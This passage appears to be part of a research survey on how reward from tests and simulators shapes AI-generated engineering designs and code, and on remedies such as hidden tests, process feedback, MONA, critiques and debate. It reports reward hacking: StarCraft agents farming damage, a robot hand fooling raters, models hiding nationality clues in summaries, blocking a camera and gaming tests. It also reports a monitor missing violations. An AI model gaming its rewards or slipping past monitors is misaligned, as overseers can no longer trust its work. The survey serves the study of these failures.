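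The patched simulator both guided the search and scored the final designs, so there was no held-out test. The cycle stops when reviewers find no more faults, but some may remain, and even a small one could account for a lead of 2.9 per cent. Checking the results with a second, independently written ray tracer would take little effort. The test for floating panels also does not measure strength, so a panel attached by one corner passes even if a strong wind would tear it off.

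The choice of a single day could matter more. One design is a dense grid with some panels tilted by 19 degrees to match the midsummer sun at noon, and its narrow channels accept light from a range of only a few degrees. In midwinter, Boston's noon sun is about 47 degrees lower. Brenner and colleagues chose one day for illustration, but anyone planning to build the grid would have to evaluate it over a full year.

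Other researchers have also fixed one exploit and then run into another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, agents playing *StarCraft II* earned points for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again. After researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Human inspection can also fail when it is used as the reward. A simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgements of whether it was holding an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it.

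Such collections do not show how common exploits are. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, reports that 38 of 2,912 attempts by 14 models, or 1.3 per cent, included an effort to gain points without doing the work. Some programs that were supposed to generate a shape returned a stored public model, which scored little better than the starting point. But even a low rate matters when a search tries many candidates. If each of 200 candidates independently had a 1.3 per cent chance of exploiting an error, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one did. The search would select that candidate if the exploit raised its score more than any honest improvement could.

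### A rocket that landed only in simulation

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to design rockets that land as close as possible to a target 5,657 metres away. The model chose the motor, dimensions, materials, fins, parachutes and launch angle. A flight simulator called RocketPy worked out where the rocket would come down. The score, out of 100, was

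75 × (1 − miss distance / 5,657 m) + 15 × (1 if the rocket stays intact, otherwise 0) + 5 × (1 − cost / $1,000) + 5 × (1 − impact speed / 25 m/s),

and no term could fall below zero. (Simonds also prints a version with only 5 points for staying intact. Its maximum would be 90, which the trained model exceeded, so the version above is probably the one used.)

The model trained with reinforcement learning outscored a human expert after about 3,000 simulations. Its best score was 95.6, and it landed a rocket 12 metres from the target. The expert, who had several years' experience of university rocket competitions, reached 91.6 but had only ten attempts.

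The four-point difference is worth about 300 metres of landing accuracy, or a reduction in impact speed from 25 metres per second to 5. A rocket that hits at 100 metres per second scores the same as one that hits at 25, so a design with useless parachutes loses at most five points for its impact speed.

The prompt also stated the wind, so the model could choose a design that would drift onto the target. A rocket that spends five minutes under a parachute drifts another 300 metres for every extra metre per second of wind, so a small error in the forecast would shift the landing point by much more than a 12-metre miss. RocketPy has predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2 per cent, but 12 metres is only 0.2 per cent of the distance to the target. Simonds also found that small changes to a design sometimes altered its flight disproportionately.

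Simonds reports no flights. *AgentsCAD* (2026) mentions another AI system, RocketSmith, whose users built and flew four rockets. The closest agreement between actual and calculated altitude was 84 per cent. A 16 per cent error in distance would put Simonds's rocket about 900 metres from its target.

The reward contained no information about:

- winds other than the one in the prompt
- variation between motors of the same type, or fins fitted slightly crooked
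- parachutes that fail to open
- how much load the rocket could bear beyond what the simulated flight required
- people near the landing site
- use of the design as a weapon.

Spare strength probably lowers the score, because thicker walls cost more and the 15 points for staying intact do not depend on how close the rocket came to breaking. The incentive to thin the walls is weak, though, as saving $20 of material earns only a tenth of a point. Misuse is a more serious omission, since a rocket that reliably hits a distant target could carry a warhead. Simonds warns that this kind of training could make dangerous technologies easier to develop.

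### Models that built parts too strong

Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, found the opposite of thinned walls. They asked four models to design aluminium parts that would carry given loads with as little material as possible. Each part also needed a safety factor between 2 and 5, which is the stress at which the metal yields divided by the highest stress in the part. The models had up to ten attempts and received the simulated stresses after each one.

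An optimiser that minimised material would bring the safety factor down to 2. The models usually started with a safety factor above 5 and lowered it, but most stopped well above 2.

| Model | Average safety factor | Below 2 | Above 5 | Above 5 without simulation results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.97 | 9% | 18% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.96 | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.04 | 0% | 32% | 80% |
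| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.18 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The procedure explains much of this. It accepted a part as soon as the part passed every check, so a model did not have to continue from 4 to 2. The models were also not trained on the results. Their first designs may reflect the generous margins that human engineers prefer, or the models may be unable to predict stress. The last column comes from only 27 designs. A quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's parts were too weak even with the simulation's help, so not every model reliably makes parts stronger than they need to be.

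The extra material could help with loads that the simulation omitted, such as vibration and heat. Berger and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could later replace the written feedback. If the reward favoured lighter parts, the safety factors would probably fall towards 2. Comparing the same models before and after such training would directly test whether outcome feedback removes safety margin beyond what was required.

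### Objects that look right but do not work

A simpler problem is that the designer leaves something out because nobody asked for it. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the name and a picture of an object, such as a wheelchair, and had them build it in software from separate parts. The strongest models scored above 95 out of 100 for keeping parts from overlapping and above 80 for stability, but the best score for whether the object would operate in simulation was 22.

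Three rounds of correction raised overall scores by only about 2 per cent. Stating the object's attributes and required functions in the prompt helped more, adding 12 points to the score for operation. The models evidently met some requirements only when the prompt stated them. Liu and colleagues say that real-world use would need further validation covering manufacturing constraints, physical assembly and functional testing. They also warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready for safety-critical engineering.

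A functional test has to suit designs that its author did not expect. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) gives the example of an alarm clock. A spring-driven clock needs winding, but a weight-driven one needs someone to raise the weight, so a test that always winds the clock would fail a working weight-driven design. The study therefore specifies the function each machine must perform, but not the mechanism. The researchers tested designs mainly in simulation, but also printed a prototype of one.

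### Parts that people have built

Evidence from hardware is scarce, and most of it comes from short tests. The company LEAP 71 designs rocket engines with software called Noyron. According to the University of Sheffield, whose engineers advised on the software, one engine printed in copper worked the first time and completed a day of test firing. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports firings of two larger engines. Noyron has physics and engineering knowledge built directly into its code, so its success is weak evidence about models trained on test scores. A day of test firing is also weak evidence of how an engine would perform over repeated flights.

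The best example of a part that went into service is much older. NASA used evolutionary search, the method behind Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, to design antennas for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how engineers built the two best designs, but the mission's requirements changed during qualification tests. The engineers changed the score to match the new requirements and evolved new antennas. The satellites launched in March 2006.

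The antennas worked in space, but the mission lasted only about three months. Three satellites without an antenna failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. No published study appears to have followed a part designed by a language model through years of use, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether such parts wear out early.

### Neglect or trade-off in each case

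| Design | Quality outside the score | What happened to it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | Damage at the worst spot | Improved | Selection helped |
| Stent | Amount of metal past the failure threshold | Got worse | Trade-off |
| Stent | Ease of crimping | Got worse | Possibly a trade-off |
| Solar panels | Physical support | Disappeared | Trade-off |
| Solar panels | Energy in other seasons | Nobody measured it | Unknown |
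| Rocket | Spare strength, accuracy in other winds | Nobody measured them | Unknown |
| Aluminium parts | Strength above the minimum | Mostly remained | Search stopped early |
| *LMBuild* objects | Ability to operate | Poor, but better on request | Neglect, without selection by score |

The two clear trade-offs each have a known mechanism. Spreading the strain lowered the stent's score but put more metal past the threshold, and removing supports let more light reach the solar panels. The link between a better score and harder crimping is less certain because the evidence comes from one design, which could have become harder to crimp by chance. The agent's main run produced 14 designs with different scores. Running them all through the fuller model would show whether crimping gets harder as the score improves, and would take about three weeks of computing at 39 hours per design.

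## Software written by AI: passing the tests and what happens afterwards

Most of the evidence about AI-made designs beyond their test scores comes from software. Developers train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests, and rank finished models by whether their programs pass tests. Open-source projects keep a public history of who wrote each line of code, who later changed it and often why, so researchers can follow a program from its tests into years of use.

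In most of the studies, researchers take a change that developers made to a real project and give an AI agent the earlier code and a description of what the change should do. The agent succeeds if its code still passes the existing tests and also passes new tests that the old code failed. These tests don't usually show whether the program is secure, easy to extend or acceptable to the people who maintain it.

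A fault in AI-written code doesn't by itself show that outcome feedback caused it. Human-written code that passed the same tests may have just as many faults, and a model may write poor code because it lacks skill, whatever its training rewarded.

### Mistakes that an agent's own tests miss

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 features in real projects. Each feature had two to ten stages, for a total of 263 stages, and each stage extended the agent's earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests, but the researchers kept the official tests hidden and never told an agent whether a stage had worked.

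In 73.8 per cent of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. Of the stages where the agent's last test had failed, 45.2 per cent still passed the hidden tests.

The researchers examined 60 hidden-test failures in which the agent's own tests had passed and had covered every requirement. In 34 of them, the written specification stated the behaviour that failed. In 12 it followed from the specification, and in the other 14 from the existing code. The agents had mostly misunderstood or overlooked information they had been given, and then written tests with the same mistake. This looks like limited skill, but the study did not compare the agents with human programmers.

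These mistakes also carry over into later stages. Agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70.2 per cent of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6 per cent of those that followed a failure. In 94.9 per cent of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report a similar problem in ten agents tested on 280 chains of 20 requests. The agents completed 95 per cent of requests given one at a time but only 51 per cent of the chains. Much of that drop is to be expected, because 20 independent requests with a 95 per cent success rate would all succeed only 36 per cent of the time. Some agents later repaired their mistakes, but a request was about twice as likely to fail if the code it built on was already broken. When asked whether finished code was correct, the agents were right only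 53 per cent of the time.

### Defects that nobody mentioned

Some defects fall outside the specification. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built Foresight-SWE, a set of 212 tasks, from pairs of changes in which developers made the first change and later had to fix a defect it had introduced. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days. They asked AI agents to make the first change without mentioning the defect, then ran the tests from both changes.

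On average, 11 models completed the original task 60.7 per cent of the time, but completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8 per cent of the time. In one task, a change made a program read a Python generator twice, although a generator yields its values only once. One extra line would have prevented the problem, but none of the 11 models added it.

These figures don't show that AI agents are worse than people. The researchers chose only changes in which the human author had missed the defect, so the humans necessarily scored zero. A fair comparison would also need tasks in which the human avoided a defect that an AI agent might introduce.

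The study gives better evidence about why the agents failed. Five of the models fixed the defect 91 per cent of the time when the researchers described it to them. They could write the repair but had not looked for the problem. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to consider edge cases that the task did not mention raised its rate of both completing the original task and handling the defect from 18.4 to 31.6 per cent, and lowered its success on the original task by only about two points. That is the expected result if the agents neglect qualities that nobody asks for. However, the same prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 worse at both, and having models review their own work usually caused a larger loss on the original task.

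### Changes that maintainers would reject

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they care about more than whether the tests pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change.

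The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poor style.

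The human and AI changes had passed the same tests, but the human authors had usually revised theirs after reviewers commented, while each model had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which suggests that models can get better at passing tests without getting worse at what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode*, published by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a newer benchmark that includes maintainers' judgement in the score. More than 20 maintainers defined what they would accept for its tasks.

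### Code that is harder to extend

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of human and AI code under the same tests. The researchers deleted functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them in a single attempt, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. The same agent then did a second task on two versions of the project, one with the rewritten functions and one with the human originals.

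Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on their own code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better on their own code in three comparisons and equally well in one, but the clearest result in favour of their own code came from only 16 tasks. When only one of the two versions led to success, it was the human version 64 per cent of the time.

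How the rewritten functions handled bad input predicted the difference better than standard measures of length and complexity, which did not explain it. For example, the agent's function might continue with an empty value where the human function would stop with an error. The existing tests did not check this, but later code sometimes depended on it. The comparison may favour the human version somewhat, because developers wrote the second set of tests for a program that contained it.

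Cuadron and Gupta made a similar comparison with newer models and found almost no difference. When the existing code had passed every hidden test so far, the agents' success rate on the next request was on average only one point lower on their own code than on human code. The largest gap for any of the 11 models was under four points. The newer models may write better code, or their code may have been tested more thoroughly first. Most of the harm in the chains of requests came from mistakes the agents had not noticed.

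In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents keep extending programs they wrote from scratch. They gave 15 models 36 problems, divided into 196 steps, and measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5 per cent.

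The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code in 473 human projects. But the humans were working on different problems, and the researchers based some of their rules for verbosity on habits seen in AI code. Programs with high scores also may not be harder to extend, since measures of this kind did not predict failure in the experiment with rewritten functions. Prompts that asked for clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated just as fast.

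### Security flaws

A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in, so ordinary tests reveal little about security. The most direct check would be to test each program's function and its resistance to known kinds of attack separately, and report a score for each.

The broadest recent figures come from automatic scanners. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, scanned a year of changes to 182 open-source projects. Per line of source code, changes by AI agents introduced 14% more security warnings than human changes, and 51% more severe ones. When agents changed the list of outside packages a project relies on, they introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities than humans did.

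Scanners raise false alarms and detect only the patterns they have rules for. The agents and humans were also doing different work, although the researchers accounted for differences between projects. The figures therefore suggest that AI-written code was somewhat less secure, but do not show that a human doing the same task would have written more secure code.

### What happens after projects accept the code

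Xia and Miller also tracked whether developers or agents later changed or deleted each line. The rate for AI-written lines was 1.11 times that for human-written lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers or agents corrected AI-written lines 1.49 times as often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of AI-written lines and 2.7 per cent of human-written lines. The rates of outright reversal did not differ significantly.

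*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much findings about the survival of AI-written code depend on the method. The researchers analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole changes and how long to follow them. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and was changed sooner in only one.

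Devin works with less supervision, and the result for its code depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in the same project often change together. Once the researchers allowed for this, a difference remained in only three of the 22, no more than they would expect from randomly relabelled code. A single change also contained 42 per cent of all Devin's lines, so counting by line gave that change a very large influence on the result.

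Rahman and colleagues then applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data. AI-written code needed 0.68 times as many bug fixes as human code when they used keywords to identify fixes among later changes, and 1.37 times as many when they used language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The language models' labels matched human labels much better than the keyword labels did, so the higher ratio deserves more weight. AI-written code plausibly needs more bug fixes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

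Code survival is an ambiguous measure. A line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Accepted changes per engineer had almost doubled after ten months, while the share that reversed earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

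This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about hidden defects. Two weeks is short compared with the median of 88 days in Foresight-SWE, and people repair many defects without reversing the original change. He and colleagues say their measures don't capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found no penalty when developers later extended code that others had written with AI.

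The company measured success by the number of accepted changes, which did not account for the quality of review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Here review quality did compete with the number of accepted changes, because each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

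*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public projects from 224 other organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest. Less review could allow more defects through. Xia and Miller found that AI-written code needed relatively more changes later in projects that accepted more work without review, though those projects may also differ in other ways.

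### Limited skill or an effect of training

None of these studies compares the same model before and after training on tests, so none can show that the training caused the faults. Comparing successive models from one company is a rough substitute. The figures below are from SlopCodeBench and cover two companies.

| Model | Steps that passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
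| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's later models passed more tests and also wrote cleaner code. Anthropic's later models wrote slightly more verbose and eroded code without passing more tests. OpenAI's results suggest that models can pass more tests without writing worse-structured code. But companies change many things between models, and they may reward clean code as well as passing tests.

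Foresight-SWE gives a hint that AI agents neglect later defects. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed 92 per cent of the original tasks but passed only 23 per cent of the tests for later defects. Qwen3.5-27B completed 18 per cent of the tasks and passed 26 per cent of those tests. The model that was better at the stated task evidently didn't show more foresight. The weaker model's score may overstate its foresight, though, because an agent that barely changes a program can avoid introducing a defect without foreseeing it.

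Researchers could test directly whether training a model to pass tests makes its programs worse in ways the tests don't measure. They would save copies of the model at several points during this training, give every copy the same tasks, and compare only the programs that passed, checking them for security flaws, unmentioned defects and ease of extension. If these programs got steadily worse as training continued, that would point to a trade-off between passing tests and these other qualities, rather than neglect of them.

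### How far this applies to hardware

The finding most likely to carry over from software to other engineering is that a capable designer can overlook a problem it would know how to fix. An AI system that designs a fusion generator in stages could also build on its own mistakes, for example by shaping the magnets around a wall that is too thin. Its own simulations might be built on the same misunderstanding that led to the mistake.

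The error rates in these studies don't carry over to physical products. Copies of a program are identical and don't wear out, so the studies contain no evidence about fatigue, corrosion or variation between parts. They also don't show whether training a design generator on test scores would lead it to make walls thinner.

Software is much easier to repair than physical equipment. In one Foresight-SWE example, a change to the testing tool Pytest caused trouble for users 23 days later, and developers fixed it two days after that. For Django, a popular framework for building websites, the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days, although 22 per cent of fixed bugs took more than a month. Users can download the corrected program. By contrast, when ITER's engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes, they had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe.

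Software is also easier to check, because a computer can run the necessary tests quickly, whereas a generator might need a new prototype after every failure. Cuadron and Gupta found that telling agents "verification failed" after each failed request, and allowing one repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent. A software company can accept less thorough review if it can correct most mistakes within days, but a manufacturer is much less able to do so when its generators are already in people's garages.

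## Choosing what to reward when tests are incomplete

A manufacturer that can't easily repair its generators after selling them has a strong reason to correct the reward before training the model that designs them. The simplest corrections improve the tests. More ambitious corrections reward the reasoning behind a design or the objections that another model raises to it.

### More tests, harder tests and hidden tests

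Once a hazard analysis has listed tritium leaks, the developer can add a monitor to the rig and a leak limit to the reward. Each addition requires more instruments and test time. Optimisation will push the design up to the new limit, so the limit has to include some margin. The reward still does not cover hazards that nobody listed.

A larger set of tests also has more loopholes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs in which small coding models could earn points through two known loopholes, and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts used one. The timing varied widely between runs, even from the same starting model. Models reached that level sooner when the easy problems came first and when they made more attempts at each problem. In simulations, some orderings of the same problems let training continue 96.6 per cent longer before exploits reached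 that level. A developer who can't close every loophole can therefore delay the exploits and stop training in time, but only with a detector that recognises them.

The developer can also vary the test conditions at random and base a design's reward on its worst results. Of the two generators compared earlier on pure and impure fuel, A failed less often in the test's mix, but B failed less often on impure fuel. Scoring each generator on its worse fuel favours B, and the developer doesn't need to know how many buyers will use impure fuel.

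A less extreme score, called conditional value at risk, averages the worst few per cent of runs. If it uses the worst 5 per cent, the developer needs about 20 times as many runs to average the same number of results as a score that uses every run. Faulty sensors and simulator errors can dominate those worst results, and one absurd condition can make every design too cautious. A failure so rare that it never happens during training still can't affect the score.

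Held-out tests don't change what a model learns, but they can help the developer decide when to stop training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score falls, further training is doing harm. These tests become less useful with repeated use. If a developer compares many models on one held-out test and keeps the top scorer, its score will tend to overstate how good it is, even though no model trained on that test. This is called the optimizer's curse. Held-out tests also tend to miss the same problems that the engineers who wrote the other tests overlooked. For example, a second test of the generator's power would not reveal that someone could turn it into a bomb.

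### Penalising changes to the surroundings

Impact measures are an attempt to discourage side effects that nobody has listed, by penalising large changes of any kind. In attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, the reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × the sum over N goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the ordinary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ measures how well the system could pursue the i-th of N extra goals after either taking the action or doing nothing. These goals can be arbitrary. Smashing a vase changes what the system could later do with vases, so the penalty applies even if the developer never thought about them. In simple simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that this penalty reduced side effects while the system still did its task.

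If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the system gains by preventing changes that other people make. If it compares the world with what would have happened had the system never acted, the system can gain by undoing its own good work. In an example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, a system earns points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as the formula does, removes this incentive but can miss delayed effects. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a system might escape the penalty by building a second system to act for it.

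The penalty is also hard to apply to a fusion generator, because cheap power for everyone is itself an enormous change. And it covers only changes that the simulation can represent, so it would not have discouraged chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) unless the simulation had included the ozone layer.

### Judging the steps behind a design

With process feedback, an overseer can reward a sound decision about wall thickness without waiting to see whether the wall cracks. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, which developed an AI research assistant. They write that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules, not because they had seen very similar telescopes succeed.

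Stuhlmüller and Byun propose dividing a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, then having people demonstrate or grade each one. Their two main reasons are that some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, come too late to train on, and that a system has no incentive to game the way people measure outcomes if nobody rewards it for them.

They concede that training a whole system on a single measure almost always produces a better score on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, such systems replaced more structured ones. The telescope is also a mixed example, because its engineers both reasoned about it and tested it for years. In 2018, a noise test shook screws and washers loose from the cover of its sunshield.

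Early comparisons of process and outcome feedback used mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that both produced similar rates of wrong answers to word problems, but sound reasoning required process feedback or a learned grader that imitated it. A solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, much as a generator can pass its power test with a hidden flaw. Their best system reduced the rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with correct answers to 3.4 per cent, from a previous best of 14.0 per cent.

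A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human marks for individual steps in solutions. A grader trained on such marks picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a grader trained on final answers.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when rewards for steps lead to the best outcome. At every point, the actions that maximize the overseer's expected total reward over all the steps must also lead to the best expected outcome. A grader that considers only the latest event can break this condition by ignoring earlier evidence.

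Meeting the condition is desirable in mathematics, where people want the right answer. But when the outcome is a generator's power, meeting it means that process feedback will favour only the most powerful designs. Under neglect, process feedback can still help, because the step rewards can favour the safer of two equally powerful generators. Under trade-off, the step rewards have to break the condition, because keeping a thick wall means accepting less power.

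Grading steps has its own weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models can exploit systematic errors in learned graders. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

A grader can also overlook an omission, such as a missing shut-off valve in a generator design. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgement of a piece of work, but they also got better at locating its first mistake. On work by AI agents, their average accuracy at this task rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across the three models tested. The gains were smaller than in mathematics because agents can fail by leaving out an action instead of taking a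 wrong one.

### Approval without later results

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If a model writes a lenient simulation and then designs a weak wall that passes it, training makes both steps more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to choose the action that maximises

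immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes it without seeing the results of the step.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. They used the same rewards for both methods in the two tasks that involved language models.

| Task | Behaviour after ordinary training | Behaviour after MONA |
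|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct tests that were trivially easy to pass | Did not use this trick |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid clues to nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

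In the programming task, the reward measured whether the model's tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced higher rewards than MONA, but the programs produced with MONA did better on held-out tests. This is direct evidence that a model can do better work while earning less reward. However, the set-up was artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

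The approval has to be independent of results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden clues to nationality came back, even though MONA still gave no credit for later rewards.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. Submitting a complete generator in one answer counts as a single step, so the developer would have to divide the work into decisions small enough for an overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems' potential for harm limited. They saw it as preparation for more capable systems.

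### Designs that the overseer does not understand

Overseers can approve only what they understand, so process feedback might prevent a model from finding a radically better design. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. A garage fusion generator may need several ideas that strange, and an overseer might reject each of them, although only building the machine would show whether it works.

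Go differs from engineering because its rules define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a strange engineering design delivers more power, it might be a discovery, or it might gain that power by giving up something the test doesn't measure.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several compromises. The overseer can commission a research team to judge an unfamiliar step, or training can give a step credit for a few later rewards. In the block-pushing task, counting rewards from further in the future tended to improve performance but made the camera trick more common. A developer can also build and test an approved design without using the result to train the model. Rejecting the designs that fail still selects for designs that pass, but much more weakly than training on every result.

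The objection is convincing for power, because nobody can judge a new kind of reactor by reasoning alone and a meter measures power well. It is weaker for wall thickness or fuel storage, where engineers understand much of what can go wrong and a short test reveals little. The developer can use outcomes for power and process feedback for wall thickness and fuel storage, as long as the reward for power doesn't outweigh the overseer's approval of a thicker wall.

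### Rewarding objections

Overseers may understand more if another model helps them. William_S's proposal to reward critiques has become an active area of research. In its simplest form, one model proposes a design, a second model raises objections, and a judge rates the design before and after reading the objections. The second model earns a reward for objections that change the rating.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in text summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that reviewers preferred a model's critiques of code with naturally occurring errors to human critiques in 63 per cent of cases. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

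These results cover text and code, where a reviewer can often check an objection quickly. An objection that a wall will crack in fifteen years takes much longer to check, so a judge is more likely to accept it when it is false. A critic rewarded for changing the judge's mind can therefore earn rewards by raising false objections. One remedy is to plant known flaws in some designs and reward the critic for finding them, though this covers only flaws that somebody thought of.

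Another remedy is debate, in which a second model answers the objections and the judge decides who is right. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate between two models, compared with 60 per cent without help.

A dishonest debater can still hide a flaw among many claims. If a model defends a generator's wall with 500 technical claims, one of which is false, its opponent may be confident that the argument fails but unable to say where. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a DeepMind proposal called prover-estimator debate. The opponent gives a probability for each claim, and the first model has to identify an unreasonable one. If the first model has made its claims too obscure for anyone to assess, it can't do this either.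 This is a theoretical result, and most of the team's experiments on debate were still unpublished in July 2026.

More explanation doesn't always help the judge. Shah and Farquhar report that AI-generated evidence helped people check facts, but that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust the AI too much and judge less accurately. AI judges may have the same weakness. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The result is still a reason to have the judge examine the stress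 calculations before reading arguments about them.

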